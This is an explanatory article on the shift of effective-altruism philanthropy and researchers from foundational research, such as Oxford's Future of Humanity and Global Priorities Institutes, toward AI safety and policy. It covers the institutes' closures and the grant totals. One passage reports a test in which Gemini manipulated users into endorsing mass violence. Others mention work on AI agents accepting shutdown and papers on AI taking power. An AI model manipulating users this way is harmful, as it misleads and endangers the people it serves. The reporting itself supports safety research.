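# The shift of philanthropic money and researchers from foundational questions to AI policy and technical work

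## What foundational research is, who paid for it, and what changed from 2024 to 2026

Philanthropists and academics around the effective altruism movement use "foundational research" to mean work on basic questions of value, priorities and long-term strategy that does not depend on a particular policy or technical system. Effective altruism uses evidence and reasoning to find the ways of helping others that do the most good. Many people in the movement also accept longtermism, the view that improving the long-run future is a key moral priority, and much foundational research addresses questions that longtermism raises.

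The two best-known academic institutes for foundational research were both at Oxford University. The philosopher Nick Bostrom founded the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) in 2005, and the Global Priorities Institute (GPI) opened in 2018. FHI closed in April 2024 and GPI in July 2025. Meanwhile, the main funders in the same circle greatly increased their spending on AI safety and policy. 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that advises people on how to do good with their careers, narrowed its focus to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. These events are weaker evidence than they look that the people who direct money and talent now value foundational research less, because different people made the decisions, and not all of them were judging the research.

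### The questions, and the names for them

The most basic questions are about value. The Global Priorities Institute's *Philosophy Research Agenda* (2024) includes the question of what rate of pure time preference is correct, meaning how much to discount people's welfare merely because they live later. A harm 500 years from now counts as much as the same harm today if the rate is zero, but only about 1/145 as much if the rate is 1% a year (1.01^500 ≈ 145).

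Another is the critical level, which is how good a life has to be before creating it makes the world better. On the simplest theories of this kind, adding a person with lifetime welfare *w* changes the value of the world by *w* − *c*, where *c* is the critical level. If *c* is low, a long future full of modestly happy people is enormously good, and human extinction is an enormous loss. If *c* is higher than those people's welfare, the same future counts as bad. No experiment can determine either number, and many comparisons between helping people now and protecting people later depend on them.

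Global priorities research is academic work, mainly in philosophy and economics, on how to do the most good with limited resources. *Introducing GPI's new research agenda*, published by the Global Priorities Institute (GPI) in 2019, defines the field by a single question close to this one. A typical example from GPI's later agenda is whether people who care about the long-term future should try to lower the risk of near-term extinction or to establish durable, well-meaning political institutions. The answer depends partly on questions about value. For example, someone who sets a high "critical level", the level of well-being above which an additional life makes the world better, has less reason to put extinction first.

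Macrostrategy is foundational research on how large-scale developments, such as new technologies, affect humanity's long-run prospects and what to do about it. Sandberg's insider history, *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024* (2024), describes much of FHI's macrostrategy as a search for "crucial considerations", which radically change the expected value of a course of action, as when a traveller finds that the map is upside down.

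An argument that Bostrom published in 2003 shows the method. It starts from premises that seem to favour developing technology as fast as possible, and concludes that they support caution. Suppose that value adds up across lives, and that a civilisation spread through space could support vast numbers of good ones. Then every year of delay in getting there loses a year of that value, but extinction would lose all of it. If the future could last a billion years, with its value spread evenly, a year's delay loses a billionth of the value, while cutting the chance of extinction by one percentage point is worth as much as avoiding ten million years of delay.

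Another macrostrategy question is which technology should come first. If a dangerous technology and a defence against it are both coming, the order they arrive in may matter far more than the date of either. Researchers call this idea differential progress. It is among the concepts in the *Macrostrategy* entry of the reference guide on the EA Forum, the movement's main discussion site.

People use these labels loosely. 80,000 Hours says in its careers guide *Macrostrategy research* that macrostrategy overlaps heavily with what people used to call global priorities research, and that the whole field has no agreed name.

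### How it differs from technical and policy work on AI

Technical AI safety work is research and engineering meant to make AI systems behave as intended and to detect when they do not. For example, FAR.AI, a research nonprofit, built a test of whether AI models will try to talk users into harmful beliefs. It found that Google's Gemini would manipulate users into endorsing mass violence, although the model refused the same request when asked directly. Founders Pledge, which advises donors and has supported FAR.AI, reports that Google then built its own tests for manipulation and reduced how often Gemini complied on those topics by more than 50 percentage points.

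AI policy work is research, drafting and advocacy on the laws, standards and company rules that govern AI. The European Union's AI Office has to enforce the safety standards in the EU's AI Act, but Founders Pledge thinks it lacks the capacity. Nonprofits have been helping the office prepare before enforcement begins. One of them, FAR.AI, is using a $500,000 grant to develop manipulation tests for the office, so a single team can do both policy and technical work.

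Each case involves a particular system or law, so a donor can learn within a year or two whether the money achieved anything. Nobody can check an answer about the critical level in that way. 80,000 Hours lists the lack of feedback as a drawback of a career in macrostrategy, because the AI systems and political dynamics in question often do not exist yet. A funder who prefers visible results will therefore lean towards technical and policy work, even without having concluded that foundational questions matter less.

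The institutes did AI policy and technical work alongside foundational research. FHI hired two technical AI safety researchers in 2011 and 2012. Its AI governance programme began in 2017 and became its largest team before leaving the university in 2021. One of the three main parts of GPI's last philosophy agenda was about AI, and one of its philosophers worked on designing AI agents that will accept being shut down.

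An organisation can shift its focus to AI and still support foundational research. When 80,000 Hours (2025) announced its new focus, it said it would judge each piece of work by how much it helps AI go better, rather than by how closely it relates to AI. Some very abstract work could meet that standard. The organisation still recommends macrostrategy to people who suit it, though it clearly prefers macrostrategy about AI.

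### A small circle of funders

Most academic funders would not have paid for much of this. Sandberg's explanation is that they prefer topics with prestige, a track record and a clear disciplinary home. The Oxford Martin School, the part of the university through which the benefactor James Martin gave his money, supplied 60% of FHI's funding from 2005 to 2016. Amlin, a reinsurance company, and private donors supplied 20% each. In 2018 Open Philanthropy granted FHI £13.3 million, about three times what those earlier sources had given in total. GPI started with £2 million from Open Philanthropy and another £2 million from two private philanthropists, according to the EA Forum's *Global Priorities Institute* entry.

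Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until November 2025, is the largest philanthropic funder in the field. Most of its money comes from Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and her husband Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook. In Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026), Alexander Berger reports that the organisation directed over $1 billion in 2025 across all its causes. Over $200 million of that came from other donors, so roughly four-fifths came from Tuna and Moskovitz.

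The other individual donor who appears often is Jaan Tallinn, a founding engineer of Skype, mainly through the Survival and Flourishing Fund. Donor advisers such as Longview Philanthropy and Founders Pledge tell wealthy clients where to give, and a few pooled funds collect donations and let a handful of specialists choose the grants. The pooled funds are small. The Long-Term Future Fund made more than 820 grants from 2017 onwards, totalling just under $35 million according to EA Funds, the organisation that housed it.

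The same people turn up in several of these places. Oliver Habryka, one of the Long-Term Future Fund's managers, started a funding platform called Lightcone Commons in 2026. Evaluators rank projects, and each funder decides how much to defer to each evaluator. Tallinn, Moskovitz and the Long-Term Future Fund are all contributing to the platform's first round. The fund is spending much of its remaining balance there, as its outgoing managers explain in *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund*.

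A few people's judgements therefore shift the whole field. If Good Ventures and its advisers lose interest in a topic, no donor of similar size is ready to fund it instead. Two or three events in different organisations may also reflect a single change of mind, so counting them separately could overstate how many people have changed their minds.

Chen (2026), in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, suspects that Tallinn and Moskovitz both have much of their wealth tied to AI. More funders may soon join them, though most of the new money would also come from AI. In September, *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (Stan, 2026) reported that the next wave of funding depended on two stock-market listings. By late November, Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, had gone public. Its seven co-founders say they will give away 80% of their equity, according to KQED's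 *Anthropic’s Record IPO Raises Hopes for a Charitable Windfall*.

### What happened, in order

- 16 April 2024: the Future of Humanity Institute closes.
- 20 March 2025: 80,000 Hours announces that it will concentrate on AGI.
- Around mid-2025: Coefficient Giving winds down its team for comparing priorities among global catastrophic risks (risks of harm on a worldwide scale, up to human extinction).
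- End of July 2025: the Global Priorities Institute closes.
- Second half of 2025: Coefficient Giving's Worldview Investigations team, which did long-range research on AI and related questions, winds down.
- 11 August 2026: EA Funds launches the Transformative AI Fund as the Long-Term Future Fund closes.

The change in the last entry was smaller in practice than on paper. The old fund could support anything that improved the long-term future, while the new one supports work on transformative AI, meaning AI whose effects on society would be comparable to those of the industrial revolution or larger. But the outgoing managers say that the old fund's money had already gone mostly to AI risk for several years. The focus did narrow somewhat, as EA Funds expects only a small minority of grants to cover subjects such as digital sentience or what a flourishing future would look like.

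### What a closure or a budget can reveal

Economists infer what people want from what they choose, and call this revealed preference. One can try to infer people's judgement about research from their choices in the same way, but the inference holds only if those people made the choices themselves and made them because of that judgement.

Both seem to hold in one case from FHI's early history. Around 2010, its researchers began to wind down their work on the ethics of cognitive enhancement. The subject still attracted plenty of academic and public interest, but according to Sandberg, they had come to think its likely impact was minor compared with that of catastrophic risks and AI. They were judging marginal value, the good that additional work would do, and they changed their own research accordingly.

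Oxford University, not Open Philanthropy, decided to close FHI, whatever its reasons. A university spokesperson told the Oxford Times that the decision followed from Oxford's regular consideration of how best to structure its research.

Probability makes the point sharper. A closure is evidence that funders have soured on foundational research only to the extent that it was more likely to happen if they had than if they had not. Take invented figures of 40% and 30% for those two chances. Someone who started at even odds should move to 4 to 3, or about 57%, which is not much of a change. Any cause that could have produced the closure anyway brings the two chances closer together. Four such causes need checking in each case:

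- The host institution may have acted for its own reasons. The things to find out are who took the decision and whether there was still money for the work.
- People may have left for other posts. A team can end because its members found somewhere better to do the same research. Departures finished off the Worldview Investigations team, whereas Coefficient Giving's leadership chose to close the team that compared catastrophic risks.
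- Reputation may have played a part, since a host or funder can come to find an association costly while still thinking well of the research. The Long-Term Future Fund's outgoing managers mention that some of the grants they most wanted to make created reputational risks for the organisation that housed them.
- One area may have grown without cuts in another. If a funder gives $10 million to foundational research and $40 million to AI safety, and later gives $10 million and $150 million, the foundational share drops from 20% to about 6% although nobody has lost a dollar.

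The fourth is that Coefficient Giving has been expanding well outside AI. Reid (2026), in *$3.5 Billion in Additional Commitments to GiveWell’s Recommendations for 2027–2028*, reports that it has committed $4.5 billion over three years to global health programmes recommended by the charity evaluator GiveWell.

A falling share of funding still shows where the newest money went, but that depends on absorptive capacity, which is how much money a field can spend well given its people and organisations. 80,000 Hours guesses that only dozens of people do dedicated macrostrategy research relevant to AI, so a funder could think very highly of their work and still struggle to give them a large sum.

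## Why the two Oxford institutes closed

FHI closed because Oxford's Faculty of Philosophy stopped it from hiring and fundraising, and three years later declined to renew its remaining contracts. Open Philanthropy, its main funder, was still making grants to it after the freeze began. GPI closed fifteen months after FHI, and nobody appears to have publicly explained why. Open Philanthropy's last listed grant to GPI dates from October 2023, so a decision by the funder may have caused the closure, but other explanations fit about as well.

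### An institute that outgrew its host

FHI belonged to the Faculty of Philosophy and relied on it for much of its administration. Faculty members from outside FHI sat on the panels that appointed its researchers, and its grants passed through a faculty account. According to Sandberg, one administrator counted the 308 emails it took to get a small grant into that account after the funder and the university had both approved it, and named that amount of work "the Oxford".

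In its first years FHI had only three salaried researchers besides Bostrom. Just before the pandemic it had about 40 staff, and most of its researchers were not philosophers. It was by then larger than the faculty that housed it, according to *The Misfit Prodigy* (2025), the fullest independent history of the institute, which the journalist Tom Ough based largely on interviews with former staff. But FHI still hired under the faculty's rules, which Sandberg says made it nearly impossible to appoint a senior person from another discipline, or anyone without a conventional academic career.

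FHI had more money than it could spend, because its spending depended heavily on how many appointments the faculty could or would process. In 2018, Open Philanthropy awarded it up to £13.4 million over three years, committing $12.3 million and making the rest conditional on successful hiring. Sandberg says that a large part of the grant stayed unspent because the faculty had little administrative capacity for hiring and later froze hiring altogether.

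FHI also gave people contracts of only two or three years, because the university makes dismissal almost impossible, and it extended perhaps 30% of them. Such an institute shrinks quickly if it cannot hire. If 40 people have contracts of two and a half years, 16 contracts end each year, and if 30% of those are extended, the institute needs about 11 new hires a year to stay the same size. FHI needed fewer, because several senior researchers stayed for well over a decade, but the three-year hiring freeze was long enough for it to lose most of its junior staff without dismissing anyone.

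### The freeze and the decline that followed

Sandberg says the faculty imposed the freeze on hiring and fundraising in 2020, while Ough says the university imposed it late that year. FHI sometimes negotiated an exception, but it generally could not take on new staff or new research scholars, who were young researchers on two-year posts.

Several of the departures that followed had separate causes. The AI governance programme left to escape the faculty's administrative restrictions. Owen Cotton-Barratt, the mathematician who led the scholars' programme, resigned in August 2021. In a letter to Bostrom that he shared with staff, he praised Bostrom's intellectual leadership but called him a bad delegator who put his own research ahead of FHI's relations with the university. The letter later reached the faculty, though not through Cotton-Barratt. Bostrom told Ough that it set FHI back administratively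 by about a year. Another researcher from this period cited weak management and a lack of strategy as reasons for leaving.

Tanya Singh, who held several senior operations posts, left in June 2022. By then the headcount had fallen to what it was when she arrived in 2017. The faculty replaced her with a part-time administrator. FHI also lost the ability to update its website that year.

Unlike an ordinary institute, FHI could not replace the people who left, so it declined after departures it might otherwise have survived. Sandberg also blames the freeze for the departures themselves. That is plausible for junior researchers who saw no future there, but less plausible for Cotton-Barratt, who had complaints about how Bostrom ran the institute.

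Open Philanthropy kept offering money. It lists eight grants for FHI, totalling about $20.4 million, and made at least two of them after the freeze began. One was $3.1 million in 2021 for the scholars' programme, which could no longer recruit. Another was $400,000 for administration and operations, sent through a charity, Effective Ventures Foundation UK. Longterm Wiki's *Future of Humanity Institute — Administrative and Operational Support* dates this grant to November 2021.

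FHI asked Open Philanthropy to argue to the university's vice-chancellor that the institute should have more autonomy. Staff told Ough that Oxford did not welcome this. The request suggests that the funder had not lost interest at that stage.

Senior staff discussed several solutions: putting a chief executive in charge of management while Bostrom kept the research, joining one of Oxford's colleges, moving to the Faculty of Physics, and leaving the university. None of these happened. Staff were reluctant to give up the Oxford name, even though the governance team had done well after leaving. They suspected, but did not know, that the Faculty of Philosophy had sabotaged the move to Physics.

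In late 2023 the faculty announced that it would not renew the contracts of the remaining staff. Lewis Hammond, an AI researcher, learned of the closure in March 2024 from a university IT worker who told him he would have to return his computer. FHI closed on 16 April. Bostrom, who was abroad writing a book, later described the closure as a relief.

### How FHI and Oxford explain it

404 Media's *Institute That Pioneered AI ‘Existential Risk’ Research Shuts Down* quotes the closing statement on FHI's website, which blamed "increasing administrative headwinds" within the faculty. The Oxford Times quotes Bostrom calling the closure "death by bureaucracy".

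Sandberg describes the final years as a gradual suffocation by faculty bureaucracy, but he also lists failures on FHI's side. It put too little effort into university politics and friendly relations with the faculty. It made serious missteps in dealing with other parts of Oxford because it misjudged how people there would take its messages. It also kept an informal structure for too long as it grew. In a personal post, *Thoughts at the End of an Era*, Sandberg compares Oxford to a coral reef full of nooks where colourful fish can hide, and FHI to a fish that outgrew its hole. He adds that FHI closed before its time.

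Former staff outside the leadership mostly support the self-criticism. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, once a senior member of FHI's staff, wrote that being uncooperative constantly did the institute serious harm. The offences that Ough describes in *Looking Back at the Future of Humanity Institute* are petty. People used Gmail instead of the university's email, or travelled without a risk assessment. Ough also reports that FHI bought a SIM card for a guest and forgot to cancel it, which left the faculty paying the monthly charges. A long run of such incidents could persuade administrators that FHI made more work for them than its size justified.

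Oxford has said very little, and neither of its two statements gives a cause. One is its remark about the best structures for research. A spokesperson gave the other to the student newspaper, Cherwell. Its *Institute accused of ‘eugenics on steroids’ shut down by Oxford University* quotes the university as saying it had taken "the difficult decision" to close FHI, and as thanking its researchers for an important contribution.

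Bostrom told Ough that Oxford had privately given him a more specific reason, which was that it lacked the operational capacity to manage FHI. Ough adds that Oxford has not contradicted this. Bostrom's account fits what Sandberg says about the unspent grant, since a faculty that struggled to process FHI's appointments in good years might well decide that it could not keep managing the institute.

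However, the evidence comes mostly from one side. Chris Timpson, who became faculty chair in 2018, declined to comment, and Oxford answered Ough's detailed questions with the statement it had already released. The magazine that published Ough's article on FHI also receives money from Open Philanthropy. The main events are still well established, because people who disagree about who was to blame agree that relations were bad, the freeze took place, people left, and the faculty ended the contracts.

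Explanations of why the faculty imposed the freeze are conjecture. Former staff believed that the freeze and several other measures were meant to stifle FHI, and some said that relations worsened when Timpson arrived. One wondered whether jealousy played a part. A former employee of the Centre for Effective Altruism, which shared a building with FHI, suspected personal grudges. Any of these could be true, but nobody has produced a document or a witness from inside the faculty to support them.

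The faculty may have thought poorly of the research. An academic in another department had the impression that the philosophers had little regard for FHI. Niel Bowerman, FHI's assistant director from 2015 to 2017, thought this was because the faculty valued highly cited papers in prestigious journals, whereas FHI valued ideas that could improve the world.

Some people who knew FHI's work also had a low opinion of it. Carla Cremer, a former research scholar there, told Ough that much of its output was poor and perhaps even harmful. In the EA Forum discussion *FHI has shut down yesterday*, one commenter sympathised with Oxford because the line between inquiry and activism had become blurred, citing FHI's proposal for a national institute for biological security.

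If the faculty did close FHI for this reason, the closure was a judgement about research value after all, but one made by academic philosophers by the standards of their discipline. A philanthropist deciding between macrostrategy and AI policy would learn almost nothing from it. Funders have since increased their funding for work close to FHI's policy proposals, which that commenter thought did not belong in a university.

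The faculty also did not turn against big-picture thinking about AI. According to Ough, within four months of closing FHI, Oxford announced a Human-Centered AI Lab in the same faculty, with entirely new staff and closer ties to classical philosophy.

### The scandals came after the freeze

Two scandals damaged FHI's reputation in its last years, and much of the press coverage of the closure dwelt on them. The first was the collapse of FTX, Sam Bankman-Fried's cryptocurrency exchange, in autumn 2022. Bankman-Fried had been planning a huge programme of longtermist giving, and FHI staff were among those who travelled that summer to the Bahamas, where he was based. His fraud damaged the reputations of people associated with him.

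The second concerned an email that Bostrom sent to a mailing list in 1996, in which he used a racial slur and wrote that Black people were less intelligent than white people. The critic Émile Torres found the email, and Bostrom published it himself in January 2023 with an apology. Some FHI staff thought the apology made things worse. Oxford suspended Bostrom while it investigated. In August 2023 it told him that it did not consider him a racist and believed his apology was sincere.

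The freeze began about two years before either affair, so neither can explain it. The bad relations go back even further. An FHI veteran told Ough about a 2019 exercise in which staff listed the main threats to the institute's survival. Many named administrative obstacles, and some specifically mentioned a hiring freeze. Bostrom wishes he had "pulled the plug" in 2019 or 2020. A commenter in the EA Forum discussion, who had been consulted about FHI's position in Oxford as part of a review before the email came to light, said the relationship was already highly dysfunctional.

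The scandals may still have influenced the late 2023 decision. Bostrom says he asked the university whether the email had anything to do with the closure, and was told it had not. This is weak evidence, because the university would have legal and diplomatic reasons to deny a connection even if there was one. The email could also have mattered more simply, through Bostrom's suspension. While suspended, he could not contact his colleagues or do any FHI business, and a source told Ough that the university refused to discuss the institute's future with anyone except its director. FHI therefore had nobody able to negotiate for it during much of its last full year.

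There is less evidence that FTX played a part. Nobody has reported that anyone at Oxford cited it, and Ough can only guess at the faculty's disgruntlement. Toby Ord, the philosopher who gave the eulogy when staff met in a pub to mark FHI's closure, called its death overdetermined. That seems fair for the last two years, since an institute that could not recruit would have been running out of people even without the scandals.

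### What the neighbouring institute rules out

GPI belonged to the same faculty as FHI, worked in the same building from 2021, and had the same main funder. If something the two institutes shared had caused FHI's troubles, GPI should have had them too.

The clearest difference between the two institutes was in their funding. In June 2021, while FHI was under its fundraising freeze, GPI received £2.4 million. Good Ventures' *Global Priorities Institute — General Support (2021)* records that the grant went through the University of Oxford. So Open Philanthropy was still offering money for longtermist research in the Faculty of Philosophy, and the university was still accepting it.

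A former FHI employee recalls that GPI went on recruiting long after FHI had to stop. GPI also brought in a new director from the University of Toronto. The recollection is better evidence than arrival dates, which alone do not distinguish the two institutes. GPI's *Update on GPI's activities and plans for 2022* reports that three philosophers took up posts between August 2021 and January 2022, well into FHI's freeze. But GPI had chosen them in autumn 2020, and at least one person also joined FHI in late 2021 on an offer from about the same time.

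This evidence counts against several explanations of the freeze. A university-wide hiring pause, like those at many universities during the pandemic, would have affected both institutes. So would a ban on research inspired by effective altruism, or a decision by their common funder to stop funding work at Oxford.

The comparison with GPI does not show that the faculty was fair to FHI, or that it had no objection to FHI's research. GPI was smaller, and philosophers and economists could recognise its work as part of their fields. Ough calls it "less zany than FHI, and more academically legible". The faculty may have disliked FHI's management, its size, its director or its unusual research. GPI differed from FHI in all of these, so the comparison can't be used to identify which of them mattered.

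FHI's closure is therefore almost no evidence of what funders think. Open Philanthropy was funding FHI when the restrictions that led to its closure began, and gave it more money afterwards. Grants must have become rarer later, but a fundraising freeze alone would have caused that.

FHI's governance team continued outside Oxford, and the funder might have paid for the rest of FHI to do the same. The staff's attachment to Oxford is enough to explain why that did not happen while FHI existed. That explanation does not cover the period after FHI closed in April 2024, so what donors funded from then on is a much better guide to their opinion than the closure.

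### GPI's purpose and its two directors

The Global Priorities Institute (GPI) set out to do global priorities research and to draw other academics into it. *History of GPI*, the closing statement on its website, lists 20 academic workshops, two series of memorial lectures, a summer fellowship and a programme for economists who had not yet started their doctorates.

The philosopher Hilary Greaves was GPI's founding director. The institute chose longtermism as its first focus and grew to 15 full-time researchers by late 2021. Greaves's strategy was to hire able postdoctoral researchers and publish in leading journals, making the subject respectable enough for others to take up. *Current plans as the incoming director of the Global Priorities Institute*, by her successor, the economist Eva Vivalt, credits Greaves with creating a community of philosophers and economists interested in global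 priorities research.

Vivalt meant to build on that community. Readers of her plans on the EA Forum welcomed a turn towards empirical economics, and one singled out the fourth item, on AI. GPI also came to rely more on a network of academics at other universities, through which it expected to have most of its impact. It kept only small groups of its own in economics and psychology.

A network of academics with permanent jobs costs a philanthropist much less than an institute does, and it can outlast the institute that built it. GPI might have closed because it had largely finished building such a network. Nobody has said so, but a funder or director could have believed this while still valuing the research highly.

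### The grants to GPI

Open Philanthropy gave GPI a seed grant in February 2018 and raised it to £2.4 million with a supplement in August 2019. Open Philanthropy's *Global Priorities Institute — General Support* says the grant would pay for three early-career research fellows, two operations staff, a larger office, visiting researchers and seminars. Further grants followed each year from 2020 to 2023.

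| Award date | Pounds | US dollars | Stated period |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2018, with August 2019 supplement | £2,410,953 | $3,112,969 | five years |
| April 2020 | not stated | $3,298,715 | not stated |
| June 2021 | £2,391,333 | $3,333,997 | four years |
| August 2022 | £2,005,206 | $2,296,001 | two years |
| February 2023 | £2,065,000 | $2,506,291 | not stated |
| October 2023 (two grants) | £2,395,000 | $3,078,461 | not stated |

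The total is about $17.6 million. As of November 2025, Open Philanthropy listed no later grant.

Open Philanthropy awarded GPI about $5.6 million in 2023, more than in any earlier year, and stopped funding it shortly afterwards. Both of that year's awards were for running costs, according to Good Ventures' *Global Priorities Institute — General Support (2023)* and *Global Priorities Institute — General Support (October 2023)*. If Open Philanthropy came to think less of GPI's work, it probably did so after October 2023. It may also have been paying for an orderly closure by then, since an institute needs money for running costs to finish its existing projects. However, Open Philanthropy sometimes labels a last payment an "exit grant", and it did not do so for GPI.

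Judging by the dates of its older grants, GPI appears to have closed when its long-term funding ran out. Counted from the award dates, the five-year grant ended in early 2023, Open Philanthropy's two-year grant of August 2022 ended in the summer of 2024, and the four-year grant ended in June 2025. GPI closed at the end of July 2025.

The grant list does not show who decided to stop, because it leaves out applications, refusals and conversations. Open Philanthropy may have refused to renew the funding. GPI may not have asked, perhaps because its leaders did not want to continue for another five years. Or the two may have agreed in 2023 on how long the money should last.

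It also does not cover all of GPI's income, and the amounts its two private founding donors gave later are not public. Still, GPI had received $17.6 million from one funder and would have had trouble replacing that support.

### GPI's turn towards AI

GPI published more on AI in 2024 and 2025, so a funder that left because it wanted more AI work would have been leaving just as GPI supplied it. GPI's closing page sorts its publications by subject and dates most of them. Of the 42 philosophy papers dated 2019 to 2023, one is listed under AI risk or digital minds (AI systems that might be conscious or have interests of their own). Of the 51 dated 2024 or 2025, 18 are, or about 35%. In psychology, 8 of the 19 papers are listed under AI and digital minds, all from 2024 or 2025.

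The shift was probably a little more gradual than it looks from these numbers. Philosophy papers often appear in journals years after they are written, so some papers on the older subjects were still coming out in 2024, and publication dates are a poor guide to when anyone started working on AI. The list also includes papers by outsiders in GPI's working paper series. But publication delays and outside papers can't explain a change as large as one paper in 42 to about one in three.

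Some of the newer papers are about whether advanced AI could take power from humanity, and others are about whether AI systems could be conscious. A few are sceptical, including one in which the philosopher David Thorstad argues against the idea that AI will rapidly improve itself to superhuman levels. The Oxford Department of Economics' *Atkinson Memorial Lecture 2025* announced GPI's last big public lecture, "Natural Selection of Artificial Intelligence", for 18 June, six weeks before the institute closed.

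So GPI did not close because it ignored AI. A funder could still have preferred technical or policy work, or thought that philosophy papers would come too late to affect anything. Those would be objections to the kind of research and its timing, not to its subject, and the closure alone does not support any particular one of these explanations.

### No public reason

GPI gave the date of its closure in its closing statement but no reason. Oxford, Open Philanthropy and GPI's former staff, including Greaves, Vivalt and Thorstad, do not appear to have given one publicly either, although a remark in a talk or podcast could easily have gone unnoticed.

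GPI wrote that its research agendas still contain many areas with substantial room for further work, that other researchers would continue many of the threads, and that people could sign up for news of any future project with the same mission. Its philosophy agenda dates from 2024, the year before it closed. GPI would have had less reason to write one if it already knew it would close, though it may have meant to leave the agenda for other researchers.

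The rival causes that mattered for FHI are harder to test for GPI. The faculty may have played a part, since it had just closed FHI, by Bostrom's account for lack of capacity, and could have been reluctant to keep running another institute. But there are no reports of a freeze at GPI, and the Department of Economics was co-hosting GPI's lecture in the final weeks. The scandals also seem an unlikely cause, because Open Philanthropy made both of its 2023 awards after FTX collapsed.

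A change of leadership is easier to imagine as the cause. Greaves had moved to a research post in Stockholm, according to a commenter on Vivalt's plans, and Vivalt was on leave from a permanent job in Toronto, to which she would normally be expected to return. An interdisciplinary institute without an obvious next director might choose to close when its grants end. The only evidence that this happened at GPI is that both directors had jobs elsewhere.

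The remaining possible explanation is the funder, Open Philanthropy, on which GPI depended. Its listed grants to GPI stopped, and in the same summer it wound down its own team for comparing priorities among catastrophic risks, whose subject overlapped with GPI's. GPI's closure is therefore some evidence that Open Philanthropy had come to value such research less, and stronger evidence than FHI's closure. But it is only modest evidence, because an institute can easily end after seven years without any change in its funder's opinion. A renewal request that Open Philanthropy had rejected, with its reasons, would be far stronger evidence, but none is public.

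## What the grant records show

Coefficient Giving, the largest philanthropic funder of AI safety, at least doubled its spending on the field in 2025 and is increasing it even faster in 2026. The two Oxford institutes cost so little by comparison that closing them can't have paid for any noticeable part of this growth. Grant records are much less useful for tracing foundational research, because funders have no category for it and many grants are never made public.

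### Coefficient Giving's AI grants

Coefficient Giving's technical AI safety team granted $46 million in 2024 and $157 million in 2025. Coefficient Giving reports more than 200 grants for 2025, so the average that year was below $800,000.

Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) gives larger totals for AI grants, $168 million in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, because it also counts security and fieldbuilding (training people and drawing them into the field). The technical team's grants more than tripled between those years. If the totals include all of them, the rest grew by about 60%, from $122 million to $194 million.

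The *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026, last updated 1 November), a digest from Manifund, a platform where donors fund projects in public, gives a third figure. It puts Coefficient's AI safety giving in 2025 at $409 million. Manifund added $324.3 million in publicly listed grants from Coefficient's fund for transformative AI to $85.0 million from one for global catastrophic risks in general. The sum therefore probably includes AI policy grants, which the $351 million does not seem to cover, and some grants that have little to do with AI.

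| What the figure covers | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical AI safety | $46M | $157M | not published |
| Technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding | $168M | $351M | over $1B expected |
| Public lists of two funds, added up by Manifund | not given | $409M | $287M listed so far |
| Biosecurity | $30M | $65M | over $150M by September |

The forecasts for 2026 disagreed at first. In March, Berger warned that Coefficient's AI giving might not increase dramatically in 2026. His staff could expand grants to existing organisations or help found new ones, and he preferred whichever led to more long-term growth, even if that meant a slower 2026. Manifund's digest, by contrast, forecasts $1 billion.

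Later figures support the digest. In September, Coefficient Giving was on track to commit over $1 billion to technical safety, security and fieldbuilding. It had committed $352 million in August alone, slightly more than in all of 2025. The trade-off Berger described was mild, because Coefficient gave its largest AI safety grant, $160 million, to a new organisation, Resolution, while also giving older grantees far more than before.

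The money committed in a year can far exceed the money spent that year, though. Coefficient's grantmakers recommended more than $70 million over two years for Redwood Research, a technical safety lab, and $68 million over three years, or about $23 million a year, for Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress. If Coefficient counts each grant in full when it makes the award, as seems likely, the amount of work it pays for will grow more slowly than the 2026 total suggests.

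### The other large funders

Several other funders expect to give much more in 2026. Manifund's figures for the largest of these funders are partly guesses, and some include giving outside AI safety.

| Funder | 2025 | Expected in 2026 | Basis of the 2026 figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Foundation | $0 | $250M | Manifund's estimate, from over $130M of grants in preparation by June |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60M | $200M | a target on a hiring page that Longview later removed |
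| Macroscopic | $30M | $100M | the most it plans to give across all its causes |
| Astralis Foundation | not given | $100M | a plan in a job advertisement |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35M | $64M | results of its main 2026 round |

The OpenAI Foundation is a nonprofit that owns a large stake in OpenAI. Its figure covers a programme on "AI resilience", which includes work on AI's effects on young people and on defences against biological and cyber attacks. By 1 November it had not published a list of the programme's grants. Macroscopic, a Swiss nonprofit formerly called Polaris Ventures, also gives to animal welfare, so its $100 million figure overstates what it will spend on AI.

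The funders in Manifund's digest gave about $570 million in total in 2025 and expect to give about $1.85 billion in 2026. Both sums count some money twice because these funders also give through one another. Coefficient's share would fall from roughly 72% to 54%. Its judgement would matter somewhat less than it did when the institutes closed, but the forecast depends on several targets that nobody has met yet.

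The Survival and Flourishing Fund's increase comes from a second funder, Dustin Moskovitz, who is also one of Coefficient's two main donors. He accounted for $29.0 million of the 2026 main round. Jaan Tallinn, the fund's original donor, accounted for the other $34.1 million, close to the $34.3 million that the fund recommended in 2025, all of which was his.

The Long-Term Future Fund, a small funder, gave $5–6 million a year through 100 to 200 grants until 2024, but its public database lists only 20 grants totaling $1.2 million for 2025. Its grantees included individual researchers without an institute, and it had almost stopped making grants before it formally closed.

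### Where Tallinn's money went in 2025

Tallinn's fund publishes the name and amount of nearly every grant, which makes its giving easier to study by cause. One analyst reviewed the websites of 89 organisations that the fund recommended in 2025 and assigned each to one or two causes, based on the organisation's work over the previous two years.

For each cause, the analyst calculated a minimum and a maximum. The minimum for AI, $28.2 million, counted only grants to organisations that clearly worked mainly or entirely on AI. The maximum, $30.6 million, also counted the full grants to organisations that did some AI work. The analyst's best estimate was the average of the two.

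| Cause | Minimum | Maximum | Average | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI | $28.2M | $30.6M | $29.4M | 86% |
| Biological risks | $2.3M | $2.9M | $2.6M | 7% |
| Other catastrophic risks | $30,000 | $292,000 | $161,000 | 0.5% |
| Everything else | $1.3M | $2.9M | $2.1M | 6% |

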